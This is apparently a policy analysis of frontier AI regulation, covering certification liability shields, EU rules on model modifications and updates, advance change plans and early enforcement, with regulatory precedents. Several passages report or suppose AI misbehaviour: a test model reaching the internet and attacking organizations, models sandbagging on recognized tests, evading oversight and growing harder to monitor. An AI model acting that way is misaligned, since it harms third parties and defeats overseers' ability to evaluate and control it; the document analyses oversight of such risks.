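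The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, then pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face hack. The bill does not appear to have moved since. Other AI bills have also stalled. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. This bill, like the SANDBOX Act, will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

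### Should certification reduce liability?

Fathom (2026), an organization that campaigns for IVOs, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. The original SB 813, which Fathom supported, offered developers protection from some lawsuits if they volunteered for scrutiny. Courts have decided few cases about harm from AI, so developers can't easily tell how much care negligence law requires. Under the bill, licensed experts would define that care in advance and update the definition faster than a legislature could.

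Whether this bargain makes people safer depends heavily on how likely they would be to win those lawsuits without it. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. Certification costs $20 million and cuts the chance to 0.6%. Another $15 million of safety work would cut it to 0.3%, but the certifier doesn't require that work. Certification shields the developer from 90% of the compensation it would otherwise pay.

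| Victims' chance of winning | Choice without the shield | Expected harm | Choice with the shield | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nothing | $100 million | Nothing | $100 million |
| 40% | Nothing | $100 million | Certification only | $60 million |
| 60% | Certification and further work | $30 million | Certification only | $60 million |

If victims have a 10% chance of winning, the developer has so little to fear from lawsuits that a generous shield isn't worth $20 million. At 40%, a developer that would otherwise do nothing takes part because of the shield. Victims' expected uncompensated losses fall from $60 million to about $58 million because there are fewer accidents, although anyone still injured collects much less. At 60%, the developer would have done everything without the shield. The shield makes the further work unprofitable, so the expected harm doubles. On these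 figures, the bargain improves safety only if victims' chance of winning is between about 21% and 50%.

Nobody knows what that chance is for AI, and it will probably change as courts decide more cases, so a permanent shield is hard to justify now. SB 813's final wording gives developers less reason to volunteer, but it preserves injured people's claims and developers' incentive to do more than the certifier asks.

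Critics also worry that IVOs would compete for clients by being lenient, since a developer choosing between two licensed IVOs has reason to prefer the one that asks for less. The US children's privacy safe harbor raises the same problem. The usual reply is that a lenient IVO risks its license, but disasters are rare, so a bad verifier can look good for a long time. If an IVO passed five models that each had a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be an 86% chance of no catastrophe within three years.

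The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this objection. It would let the Under Secretary revoke a license for inadequate safeguards, without waiting for a disaster, and order a fresh assessment to check an IVO's findings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry. These checks need government staff who can evaluate frontier models themselves. They could also be hard to use if there were only two or three IVOs, because closing one might leave a major developer with no one to assess it.

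A related fear is that IVOs would set their standards too low. Supporters can answer that several IVOs trying different methods might find better tests than one agency would, and that the government must approve each plan. That answer is persuasive for hazards where someone can show that one test predicts harm better than another. Without such evidence, officials would have little to judge a plan by except its thoroughness.

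Virginia chose to study these problems before licensing anyone. As introduced, its SB 384 would have created IVO licenses and an AI safety advisory board, according to the Virginia Public Access Project (2026). Legislators reduced the bill to a study and passed it by votes of 84–14 and 40–0, Fathom reported in April. The final text, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), required a joint commission to report by 1 November 2026 on the risks of AI used in the state, current ways of judging safeguards, other states' approaches and the cost of a scheme. The commission also had to consider whether "identifiable and measurable metrics" of risk are available. Without such metrics, a licensed verifier could check that a developer followed its procedures but couldn't show that its models are safe.

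## Does the protection survive when the model changes?

A regulator or outside assessor judges a model as it stands on one date, and the developer usually changes it soon afterwards. Most of the protections therefore last only while the facts behind them stay roughly the same. Often only the developer knows when those facts have changed, so an exemption or a favorable assessment can lapse in substance without anyone else noticing.

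The problem is worse for agents, because an agent can gain ability while its underlying model stays the same. Suppose a model gets each step of a job right 90% of the time, and the steps are independent. It will finish a 20-step job without a mistake about 12% of the time (0.9^20). If better software lets it check its own work and raises its accuracy on each step to 98%, it will do so about 67% of the time. New tools or a longer context (the amount of text a model can process at once) can have similar effects. None of these changes adds to the computation used in training, so the gains don't count toward a compute threshold.

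### One model from pretraining to retirement

The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pretraining run until it goes out of use. Anything the developer later does to it, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. A company that adds reinforcement learning in March and new tools in June still has one model, with one set of documents to keep up to date.

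This means the developer does not have to notify the Commission about every version, but must keep assessing and reducing systemic risks after a successful assessment at release.

The August 2027 compliance deadline for models released before August 2025 covers those models throughout their lifecycle. A company that released a chat model in May 2025 and has since turned it into a capable agent seems to keep the extra time, provided it hasn't pretrained a new model.

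Compute also accumulates over the model's lifecycle. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%, so a model with a reported total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10^25, slightly over the threshold. Another 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning would bring the reported total to 9 × 10^24 and make the true total more likely to exceed the threshold. A developer this close should measure its compute more precisely before training the model further.

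The boundary between two models is less clear when a developer uses distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The Commission doesn't count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller one's total, which suggests that the two can be separate models. But it also mentions distillation among the techniques that make a model hard to delineate. A developer whose small model is nearly as capable as its large one would be unwise to assume that the small one is out of scope.

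### When a developer must reopen an exemption

A developer that has persuaded the European Commission that its model is not a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission again if there is a "substantial change in any of the facts" behind the decision. The duty also applies when the developer learns that such a change is coming, so a firm plan to upgrade the model can trigger it. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

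The relevant facts can include the tools and context length the developer described in its application. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which forecast a benchmark score between 60% and 72%, obtained its exemption after also saying that its model would have no tools. It later lets the model run code, and the score rises to 74%. The developer clearly should notify the Commission, because the new score is outside its forecast range. If the score rises only to 69%, the need to notify is less obvious, but the statement about tools is now wrong and a cautious developer would still notify.

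The guidelines don't define "substantial" or set a specific deadline for this second notification. They also leave some doubt about whether, if the Commission changes its mind, the extra duties begin with the new decision or with the upgrade that gave the model its new abilities. A developer that releases the upgrade before notifying therefore risks having been in breach in the meantime.

A developer can make an exemption last longer by including likely upgrades in the original application. If the developer had forecast the model's score with and without a code tool, it could argue that adding the tool later changed none of the facts. The higher forecast would make the exemption harder to get, but the developer would learn early whether the upgrade was likely to end the exemption.

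The 2026 amendments to the European Union's AI Act apply a similar approach to the systems that the AI Office supervises, such as an agent that a company builds on its own model. Under the new Article 75b, the Office can end an investigation by making the company's promises binding. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its promises, or the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

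### When another company changes the model

Many agents run on a model that one company trained and another modified. The European Commission considers the second company the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

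For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the line is 2 × 10^25. If the modifier can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, the line is a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. In this example, the line is six times lower for a modifier without the figure, so the modifier has good reason to ask the original developer for it.

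A company that modifies a systemic-risk model enough to cross the threshold takes on the full systemic-risk duties. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission. The original developer's signature on the Code of Practice doesn't cover the company, which must sign the Code itself or show compliance in another way.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently be large enough to reach the compute threshold. That makes the test easy to apply but a weak measure of ability. A startup could train the model to operate computers, and make it much more useful for cyberattacks, with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than 1% of the original compute in this example and far below the threshold. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that the change was significant, but the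 startup would have little reason to expect this.

Successive modifications can also add up. If one company adds 30% to the original training compute and another then adds the same amount, the total has grown by 60%, but neither company has passed the one-third threshold. The guidelines don't explain how to treat such cases.

Responsibility for smaller modifications seems to stay largely with the original developer. The Commission justifies the one-third line partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk, which implies that the developer should try to foresee the effects of smaller ones. If customers fine-tune a model through the developer's service, the developer still controls the parameters, and the Commission may treat the changes as the developer's own. A developer that publishes its parameters has much less control,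 because it can't withdraw copies that other companies have already downloaded.

### Lighter checks for similar models

Developers release new versions too often to repeat every test each time. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) therefore reduces the work for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The Commission treats all versions as one model, but the Code makes this comparison between individual versions, so a developer can compare an update with the version it replaces.

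The older version must qualify as a "safe reference model". Normally this means it has been through the full risk assessment, the developer found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report. A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify without these steps. In either case, the developer must know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

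The new version then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new version could cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference in its design, abilities, tools or safeguards could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk.

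The developer applies these conditions to each systemic risk separately, with a margin for uncertainty. A version can therefore meet them for the risk of biological weapons but not for the risk of cyberattacks.

The main benefit is that the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators for a risk on which the version qualifies. The Code says 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations, and gives the same period as an example of how long a public call for evaluators might stay open. If one followed the other, the developer would save about eight weeks. It also doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the model to study that risk after release. If the version qualifies on every identified risk, the developer doesn't have to update the Model Report every six months, as the Code otherwise requires for a developer's most capable models. It also doesn't have to publish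 a summary of the report for a model that qualifies.

The developer must still identify the risks, run the light benchmarks and explain in the Model Report why the version qualifies. The relief is more useful for routine updates than for a new flagship model, which will usually score higher than its predecessor.

If the reference model loses its status, for example because an incident shows that its risks were unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. That is a long time when companies replace models every few months. However, the six months apply only to the missing work, so the developer must still act without waiting if the newer version's own risks are unacceptable.

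Small increases could also add up if developers compared each version with the one just before it. Five updates that each added two points to a cyberattack score would together add ten. Under what is probably the better reading of the Code, a version that skipped part of the assessment can't serve as a reference, so the developer must keep comparing new versions with the one it fully assessed.

### An update that adds a code tool

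In this invented example, a developer fully assessed a chat model in February and sent its Model Report to the AI Office. In June, without further training, it wants to let the model run code and to increase its context window from 200,000 to a million tokens. The developer runs its light benchmarks for the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to consider.

| Risk | Score in February | Score with the update | Does the lighter treatment apply? |
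|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 61% | 63% | Doubtful, because the model could now run biological design software |
| Loss of control | 18% | 39% | No |
| Cyberattacks | 22% | 47% | No |
| Harmful manipulation | 35% | 35% | Probably |

The weapons score barely changes, but a question-and-answer test might not show what the model can do with design software. The developer should treat the model's use of that software as a new risk scenario and test it properly. For loss of control and cyberattacks, the higher scores are enough to show that the risk has changed.

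The Code lists additional tools as an example of a change that can undermine a Model Report. Because the developer chose to make this change, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate and skip the outside evaluation for manipulation. If the model is among the developer's most capable, the six-monthly updates are still required, because the model would have to qualify on all the risks to be exempt from them.

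The developer could have avoided much of this by testing the model with a code tool in February. The Code requires evaluators to test with tools that match those the developer plans or is considering for the model. If the February report had covered a version with the tool and found its risks acceptable, the developer could have used that version as the reference in June.

A favorable report can also become out of date even if the developer changes nothing. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists incidents involving similar models and better evaluation methods among the reasons for an update. The developer must therefore state in the report which foreseeable conditions would invalidate the report's reasoning. It must also monitor the model after release and run lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, such as when the model gets more users or more computing power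 to answer each request.

### Approving changes in advance

Some regulators let a company get approval for future changes along with the original product. The AI Act allows this in a limited form for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools. These systems normally need a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

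The exception could cover a hiring agent that learns from recruiters' corrections if its provider had documented how it would learn and how much its performance could change. An agent that the provider retrains by hand every quarter might not count as continuing to learn. Providers of hiring systems also carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no authority approves the plan in advance, and one could dispute it later. The European Union amended Article 43 in July 2026, so providers should check the current wording before relying on the exception. The exception doesn't apply to the duties on general-purpose models.

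The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such plans itself. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a medical device manufacturer submits a plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and the method for making and testing them, including the pass marks that the changed device must meet. FDA must be satisfied about each change before it authorizes the plan. The manufacturer can then make the changes without another application, a right that Congress put into law in December 2022.

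An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. FDA authorized it in February 2020, and its maker used a change plan for later modifications. For software like this, a plan might allow retraining on images from additional ultrasound machines if the new version performed at least as well as the old one on a fixed test. The plan couldn't allow the software to start diagnosing lung disease, because changes must stay within the device's intended use, according to Healthcare Dive.

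The protection depends on following the plan exactly. If a retrained version fails its pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan and will probably need a new application. Selling a device that departs from the plan generally breaks the law, and FDA can seek its seizure or an injunction. Another company that seeks clearance by comparing its product with the device must use the version FDA authorized, before any changes under the plan, so that a series of unreviewed changes doesn't become the new baseline.

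### Could a developer plan capability changes this way?

No EU procedure lets a developer of a general-purpose model get binding approval for a list of future changes. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would leave the treatment of substantial modifications to later regulations. But a regulator could borrow much of the FDA's method. Under that method, the developer in the example could have asked in February for permission to add a code tool, extend the context and use up to 10^24 FLOP of further training, as long as the model stayed below 30% on the cyberattack benchmark.

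The limit would need a margin for error. If the benchmark has 200 tasks, the model must score about 24% or less for the developer to be 95% confident that its true rate is below 30%. With 1,000 tasks, it could score about 27%. The developer would also have to test the changes together. If the tool, the longer context and the extra training each added four points to the original 22%, each would pass alone, but together they would take the model to 34%, or more if they reinforced each other.

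In the example, the tool and the longer context together take the score to 47%, so the developer would have to stop and return to the regulator. The developer would still benefit from knowing in February which result would end its permission, because it could schedule the tests early enough to change the product.

Such a plan is harder to trust for a general-purpose model than for a medical device. The ultrasound software has one purpose, and specialists can judge whether its images are good enough. A general-purpose model has no intended use narrow enough to rule out most changes. Training that improves its programming might also make it better at attacking industrial equipment or avoiding human oversight, and the plan's pass marks cover only the abilities that someone thought to test.

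The Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behavior, and a change plan could require it too. The permission could then end as soon as testers found a dangerous ability outside the plan, but this would help only if they found it before release. A model could also pass by recognizing the test and deliberately performing badly, so the Code requires developers to minimize that risk.

A plan also covers only what the developer itself does. If a customer builds much better software around an unchanged model, the resulting agent may exceed a limit that the developer has respected. The developer might learn of this through monitoring, but often only after people have started using the agent.

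Advance approval would therefore suit narrow changes, such as making a model faster or adding a tool that evaluators have already tested with it. It would suit broad reinforcement learning much less well, since such training is often meant to help the model handle work its developer didn't specify. For that kind of training, a regulator could reasonably approve the testing method in advance but wait for the results before approving the release.

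## Do these protections weaken enforcement?

Signing the EU's Code of Practice doesn't seem to shield a developer from investigation. In early December 2026 the two companies closest to a formal investigation were OpenAI and Anthropic, and both have signed the whole Code. But the European Commission has had the power to fine model providers for only four months and keeps most of its work confidential, so a subtler effect could easily go unnoticed. Four older programs have longer records, and some did weaken enforcement, usually because nobody checked whether companies deserved the protection they claimed.

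### How to recognize weakening

A protection weakens enforcement if the regulator investigates protected companies less often than their conduct warrants, learns less about them, or punishes the same breach more lightly. It also weakens enforcement if companies behave worse because of it.

Comparing the shares of signatories and other providers under investigation can give a misleading picture of favoritism. Suppose 2 of 20 signatories and 3 of 10 other providers have broken the rules, and the regulator investigates one of the two signatories and all three of the others. It has then investigated 5% of signatories and 30% of other providers. This sixfold gap overstates favoritism, because signatories also broke the rules only a third as often. The important figure for deterrence is the chance that a breach leads to an investigation, which is 50% for signatories and 100% for the others.

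Outsiders can compare how the regulator responds to similar public incidents, what it asks of each company, and what fines it imposes, but they can't count undetected breaches. Developers' conduct is the hardest to judge, because most of their safety work is private and the companies that sign a code of practice may have been more careful anyway.

### The first four months of EU enforcement

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers that include ordering a provider to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) notes that refusing an information request can by itself lead to a fine.

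Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, found the AI Office very cooperative until it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Office assumed in these requests that providers had already checked whether their models were in scope, prepared their documentation, and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters another way. Providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their extra duties under Article 55.

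Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission's safety questions to AI developers covered how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

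The next round concerned the Hugging Face hack and a second summer incident, in which an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that the Commission wanted answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

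In November, according to a report Uuk relays, the Commission asked for more information about how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who said more cautiously that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By 6 December the Commission had announced no fines and no formal proceedings against a model provider under the Act.

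The regulator can also get information from sources other than developers. The European Commission has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with a provider, another for companies that build on someone else's model, and a tool for complaints about the AI systems the Office supervises. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, national authorities can also ask the Commission to act. But there is no obvious dedicated channel for victims of an unreleased test agent, and the Commission has not published the number of reports it has received.

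### Has signing made a difference?

The best evidence is how the Commission chose which companies to question in August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already had very close dialogue with some of them. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. In both cases she described a choice based on cooperation and did not mention the Code.

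The September list had 21 full signatories, so if the Commission questioned at least 31 companies about copyright, at least 10 of them had not signed the copyright chapter. This doesn't show that non-signatories were more likely to be questioned, because the Commission has not named the companies it questioned and many more companies provide models without signing.

Signing could still reduce formal requests indirectly. The Commission offered signatories closer cooperation during the first year, and close cooperation seems to have spared some companies a formal request in August. Whether that weakens enforcement depends on what the AI Office learned informally. Article 101 provides for fines for misleading replies to a formal request but not for misleading remarks in a meeting, so a regulator that accepts conversation in place of formal answers gives up some leverage.

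The AI Office sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic once it judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient. That is reassuring, although two highly publicized hacking incidents were probably enough to make it act. A better test would be a signatory with a less public problem, such as a risk assessment that omitted an awkward scenario, but the Commission has reported no such case.

The Commission has not fined anyone yet, so there are no penalties to compare. If it fines OpenAI or Anthropic, the decision should show how much credit a signatory gets for following most of the Code while failing at something important.

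### Is the Commission moving too slowly?

Some critics blame weak enforcement on the regulator's pace and resources, without mentioning the Code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's President, accused the Commission of failing to keep up with AI and said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The newsletter also summarizes a *New York Times* investigation that found only about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) had reported 36 people in the evaluation unit in July.

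The Commission rejects the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that developers should "get their house in order" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Virkkunen later promised that the EU would keep enforcing its rules, and according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU insists that the law is powerful enough. These answers show that the Commission has strong powers, which few of its critics dispute, but give little evidence about whether it has the staff to use them.

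Four months without a fine is normal for the Commission. Under the Digital Markets Act, it opened its first investigations within three weeks of the main duties taking effect in March 2024 and imposed its first fines about 13 months later. Under the Digital Services Act, its case against X took almost two years from opening to fine. At either pace, an AI developer would probably have replaced the model before the case ended. Interim demands, such as an order to fix a security weakness, may therefore matter more than the fine.

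A gap in the Act could protect developers more than the Code does. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both summer incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also treats the question as open. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument fits the Commission's view that a provider's duties begin when pretraining starts. The exemption would be harder to invoke for a model already on sale in the EU, but in September the Commission declined to say which versions were available there.

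If the Commission lost on this point, enforcement would weaken for signatories and non-signatories alike. The Code might even help enforcement, because a signatory has promised in writing to manage risks throughout a model's lifecycle. But the promise would not extend the Act, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act.

### What a developer's documents can prove

Most protections assume that the regulator can tell whether a company has met the conditions. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, several AI policy groups and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. According to Uuk, the signers want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and evaluation results.

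An outside review from October 2026 gives a good idea of how much checking is needed. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developer did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave as its best guess that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

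METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. It also concluded, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator with only the public report would have been too optimistic about that monitoring.

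The AI Office is in a better position than the public, because it receives signatories' Model Reports and can demand more documents. But unredacted documents solve only part of the problem. A hypothetical calculation shows why. Suppose 10% of models pose an unacceptable risk. Developers report a low risk for 95% of the acceptable models and, because their methods miss a lot, for 70% of the unacceptable ones. After reading a favorable report, the regulator should put the chance of an unacceptable risk at

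0.10 × 0.70 / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 7.6%.

The favorable report has barely changed the chance that the model is dangerous, which was 10% without it. If independent testing gave only 20% of dangerous models a favorable report, that chance would fall to 2.3%.

Some of a developer's claims are much easier to verify than others. The AI Office could compare reported compute with data-center records, rerun a benchmark if it has access to the model, or sample raw monitoring logs to see what the monitors missed. It has no comparable way to confirm that a model has no hidden goals, especially if the model can recognize a test. When a protection depends on claims like this, developers in effect qualify for it by following a procedure.

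METR's reasoning also affects how long an assurance should last. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, the assurance weakens with each upgrade, even if the safeguards stay the same.

Outside evaluators can supply some of the missing expertise, provided they are independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts from 19 organizations discussed the proposal in July, and the AI Office may still change it. Experience with the older programs suggests that financial independence deserves particular attention.

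### False claims under the EU-US Safe Harbor

EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weaker privacy protection. In 2000 the European Commission decided that American companies could receive data from the EU if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles. A company certified itself to the US Department of Commerce each year without having to be inspected first, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could sue it for deception if it broke its promise.

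Chris Connolly of the consultancy Galexia examined the program in *The US Safe Harbor – Fact or Fiction?* (2008). The official list had 1,597 entries, but only 1,109 organizations remained after Connolly removed duplicates and lapsed members. Of those, only 348 met the basic requirements on enforcement and dispute resolution. Another 206 organizations falsely claimed on their websites to be members. By 2013, Connolly's count of false claims had risen to 427.

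The FTC brought no Safe Harbor case until 2009, nine years after the program began. By late 2013, the program had more than 3,200 members and the FTC had brought 10 cases. It then increased enforcement, largely under European pressure, and eventually brought 39 cases in total. Most of these concerned companies that had let their certification lapse, which is the easiest violation to prove and probably not the most harmful.

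The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the arrangement in October 2015, in a case brought by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. The Court objected mainly to US authorities' access to Europeans' data, which the companies' promises could not prevent. It also held that the Commission had exceeded its powers by restricting national data protection authorities' ability to investigate. More than 4,000 companies lost their protection at once, including those that had kept all their promises.

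The Safe Harbor program did give the FTC promises to enforce. The United States had no general privacy law, so a company's public promise was often the best legal basis for a case. In 2011 the FTC relied partly on Google's Safe Harbor promises to obtain a settlement that required outside privacy audits for 20 years.

False claims of membership are a minor danger for the EU's AI Code, because anyone can check them against a list of about 20 names. False or careless claims about safety work are a greater danger. Connolly found most of the Safe Harbor failures by reading websites, and regulators still left them alone for years. A missing cyberattack test would be much harder to spot. The Court's ruling applies more directly. A company's good conduct can't make a protection valid if the Commission had no authority to grant it, and the Court could take the same view of an overgenerous reading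 of the AI Act.

### Private supervisors for children's privacy

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 relies on private supervisors. Industry bodies write guidelines that the FTC approves, and a website or app that follows them counts as complying with the FTC's rules. The bodies must review each member at least once a year, and members usually pay them for this.

The FTC found that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe, one of the best-known bodies, skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised across its privacy seals. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case in 2014. Three years later it paid New York State $100,000 over inadequate checks for tracking technology on children's websites.

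The FTC approved its first program in 2001 and didn't remove one until 2021, when Aristotle International left after FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members properly. The games company Miniclip kept claiming to belong to a program for four years after its membership ended.

In *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*, Reyes and colleagues (2018) ran 5,855 popular free children's apps for Android and recorded what data they sent out. Most potentially violated the law. The more than 200 apps that private programs had certified did not look clearly better than the rest. This is more direct evidence about conduct than any regulator's case count, though the study measured potential violations, and only a court could decide whether each one was illegal.

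These failures are a serious warning for California's and Congress's plans for independent verification organizations, which would also assess the companies that hire them. The failures are less relevant to the EU Code, because the AI Office supervises signatories itself. An AI verifier would have fewer clients, so it could examine each one more thoroughly, but losing one of three clients would hurt it far more than losing one of several hundred.

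The FTC tightened the program in 2025. Supervisory bodies must now publish lists of the members they have certified and give the FTC more information about how they oversee those members. Requiring the lists would be an easy condition to copy, and researchers can use them to compare certified products with others.

### Why few taxpayers ask first

Advance tax rulings are binding and confidential enough to protect business secrets, but Yehonatan Givati argues in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (2009) that American taxpayers use them surprisingly little, and that fees and delays don't explain why. The standard fee had reached $38,000 by the early 2020s, which is trivial for a large company. In Givati's account, the main deterrent is strategic, because requesting a ruling alerts the tax authority to a doubtful position and puts that position in front of its best specialists.

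In a made-up case, a company claims a deduction that would cut its tax by $10 million and thinks there is a 40% chance that the tax authority would reject it. If the company says nothing, it has a 10% chance of being audited, and losing would cost it $12 million, which is the tax plus a 20% penalty. Its expected cost is 0.10 × 0.40 × $12 million, or $480,000. If it asks for a ruling first, it has a 40% chance of paying $10 million, for an expected cost of $4 million. Asking is cheaper only if the chance of an audit is above 83%.

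This logic applies only partly to AI. A developer whose model passes the EU's compute threshold must notify the Commission anyway, so arguing for an exemption reveals little that it could have kept private. The AI Office also knows who the leading developers are and can question all of them, but it may not know that one of them skipped a difficult test. A developer with such a weakness has good reason to stay silent, while one with a strong program gains from approaching the regulator. The regulator should therefore expect its most cooperative companies to be safer than average, and spend much of its time on companies that don't approach it.

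### Apple's Irish rulings

In the Apple case, two of the company's subsidiaries did ask for tax rulings. Ireland issued them in 1991 and 2007, accepting a method for dividing the subsidiaries' profits between their Irish branches and "head offices" elsewhere. The Commission found that these head offices existed only on paper. It calculated that one of the subsidiaries had paid an effective tax rate of 1% on its European profits in 2003 and 0.005% in 2014.

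In 2016 the Commission decided that the rulings were illegal state aid, meaning a selective advantage from a government, and ordered Ireland to recover up to 13 billion euros plus interest. A lower court annulled the decision in 2020, but the Court of Justice restored it in September 2024. Apple had to pay tax going back to 2003 even though the Irish authorities had approved its method. The Commission lost similar cases over Starbucks and Fiat, so the risk to an ordinary ruling is smaller than the Apple case alone suggests.

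Ireland spent eight years in court arguing that it should not collect billions of euros, because it wanted to protect its reputation among foreign investors. A regulator that had promised an AI developer certainty would feel a similar pressure. The rulings were also secret and had no end date, and the 1991 ruling applied for 16 years. Publishing them and setting an end date might have exposed the problem sooner. They drew public attention mainly after a US Senate inquiry in 2013.

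An AI exemption would involve less money and a different area of law. The Commission would also be making the decision itself, so a developer in the EU would not face quite the same conflict as Apple. An American developer might face it, because a favorable answer from one state would not bind another state or the federal government.

### Upstart and the no-action letter

The closest precedent for an evolving AI model comes from consumer finance. Upstart, an online lending platform, uses a machine learning model that considers education and employment as well as credit history to decide who gets a loan. Such factors can disadvantage minority borrowers even if the lender never considers race. In September 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its first "no-action letter" to Upstart, in which staff said they did not currently intend to recommend action against the company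 under a federal law on lending discrimination.

In return, Upstart had to test its model for unfair effects and report the results to the Bureau, which published some of them in 2019. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower, and the Bureau reported no disparities by race, ethnicity or sex that called for further analysis. These figures came from Upstart's own simulations, so they have the same weakness as an AI developer's risk report. They still gave the Bureau information about a lending model that it would have had trouble getting without an investigation.

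Outsiders also questioned Upstart's lending. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, submitted nearly identical applications to Upstart and calculated that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay almost $3,500 more on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the method but later agreed to let an outside law firm monitor its lending.

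The Bureau renewed the letter for three years in November 2020. But in 2022 Upstart wanted to add many new variables to its model, and the letter gave the Bureau time to review such changes first. Upstart asked the Bureau to end the letter to avoid the wait, and the Bureau agreed in June. Three months later the Bureau scrapped the whole policy after concluding that it had not achieved its aims.

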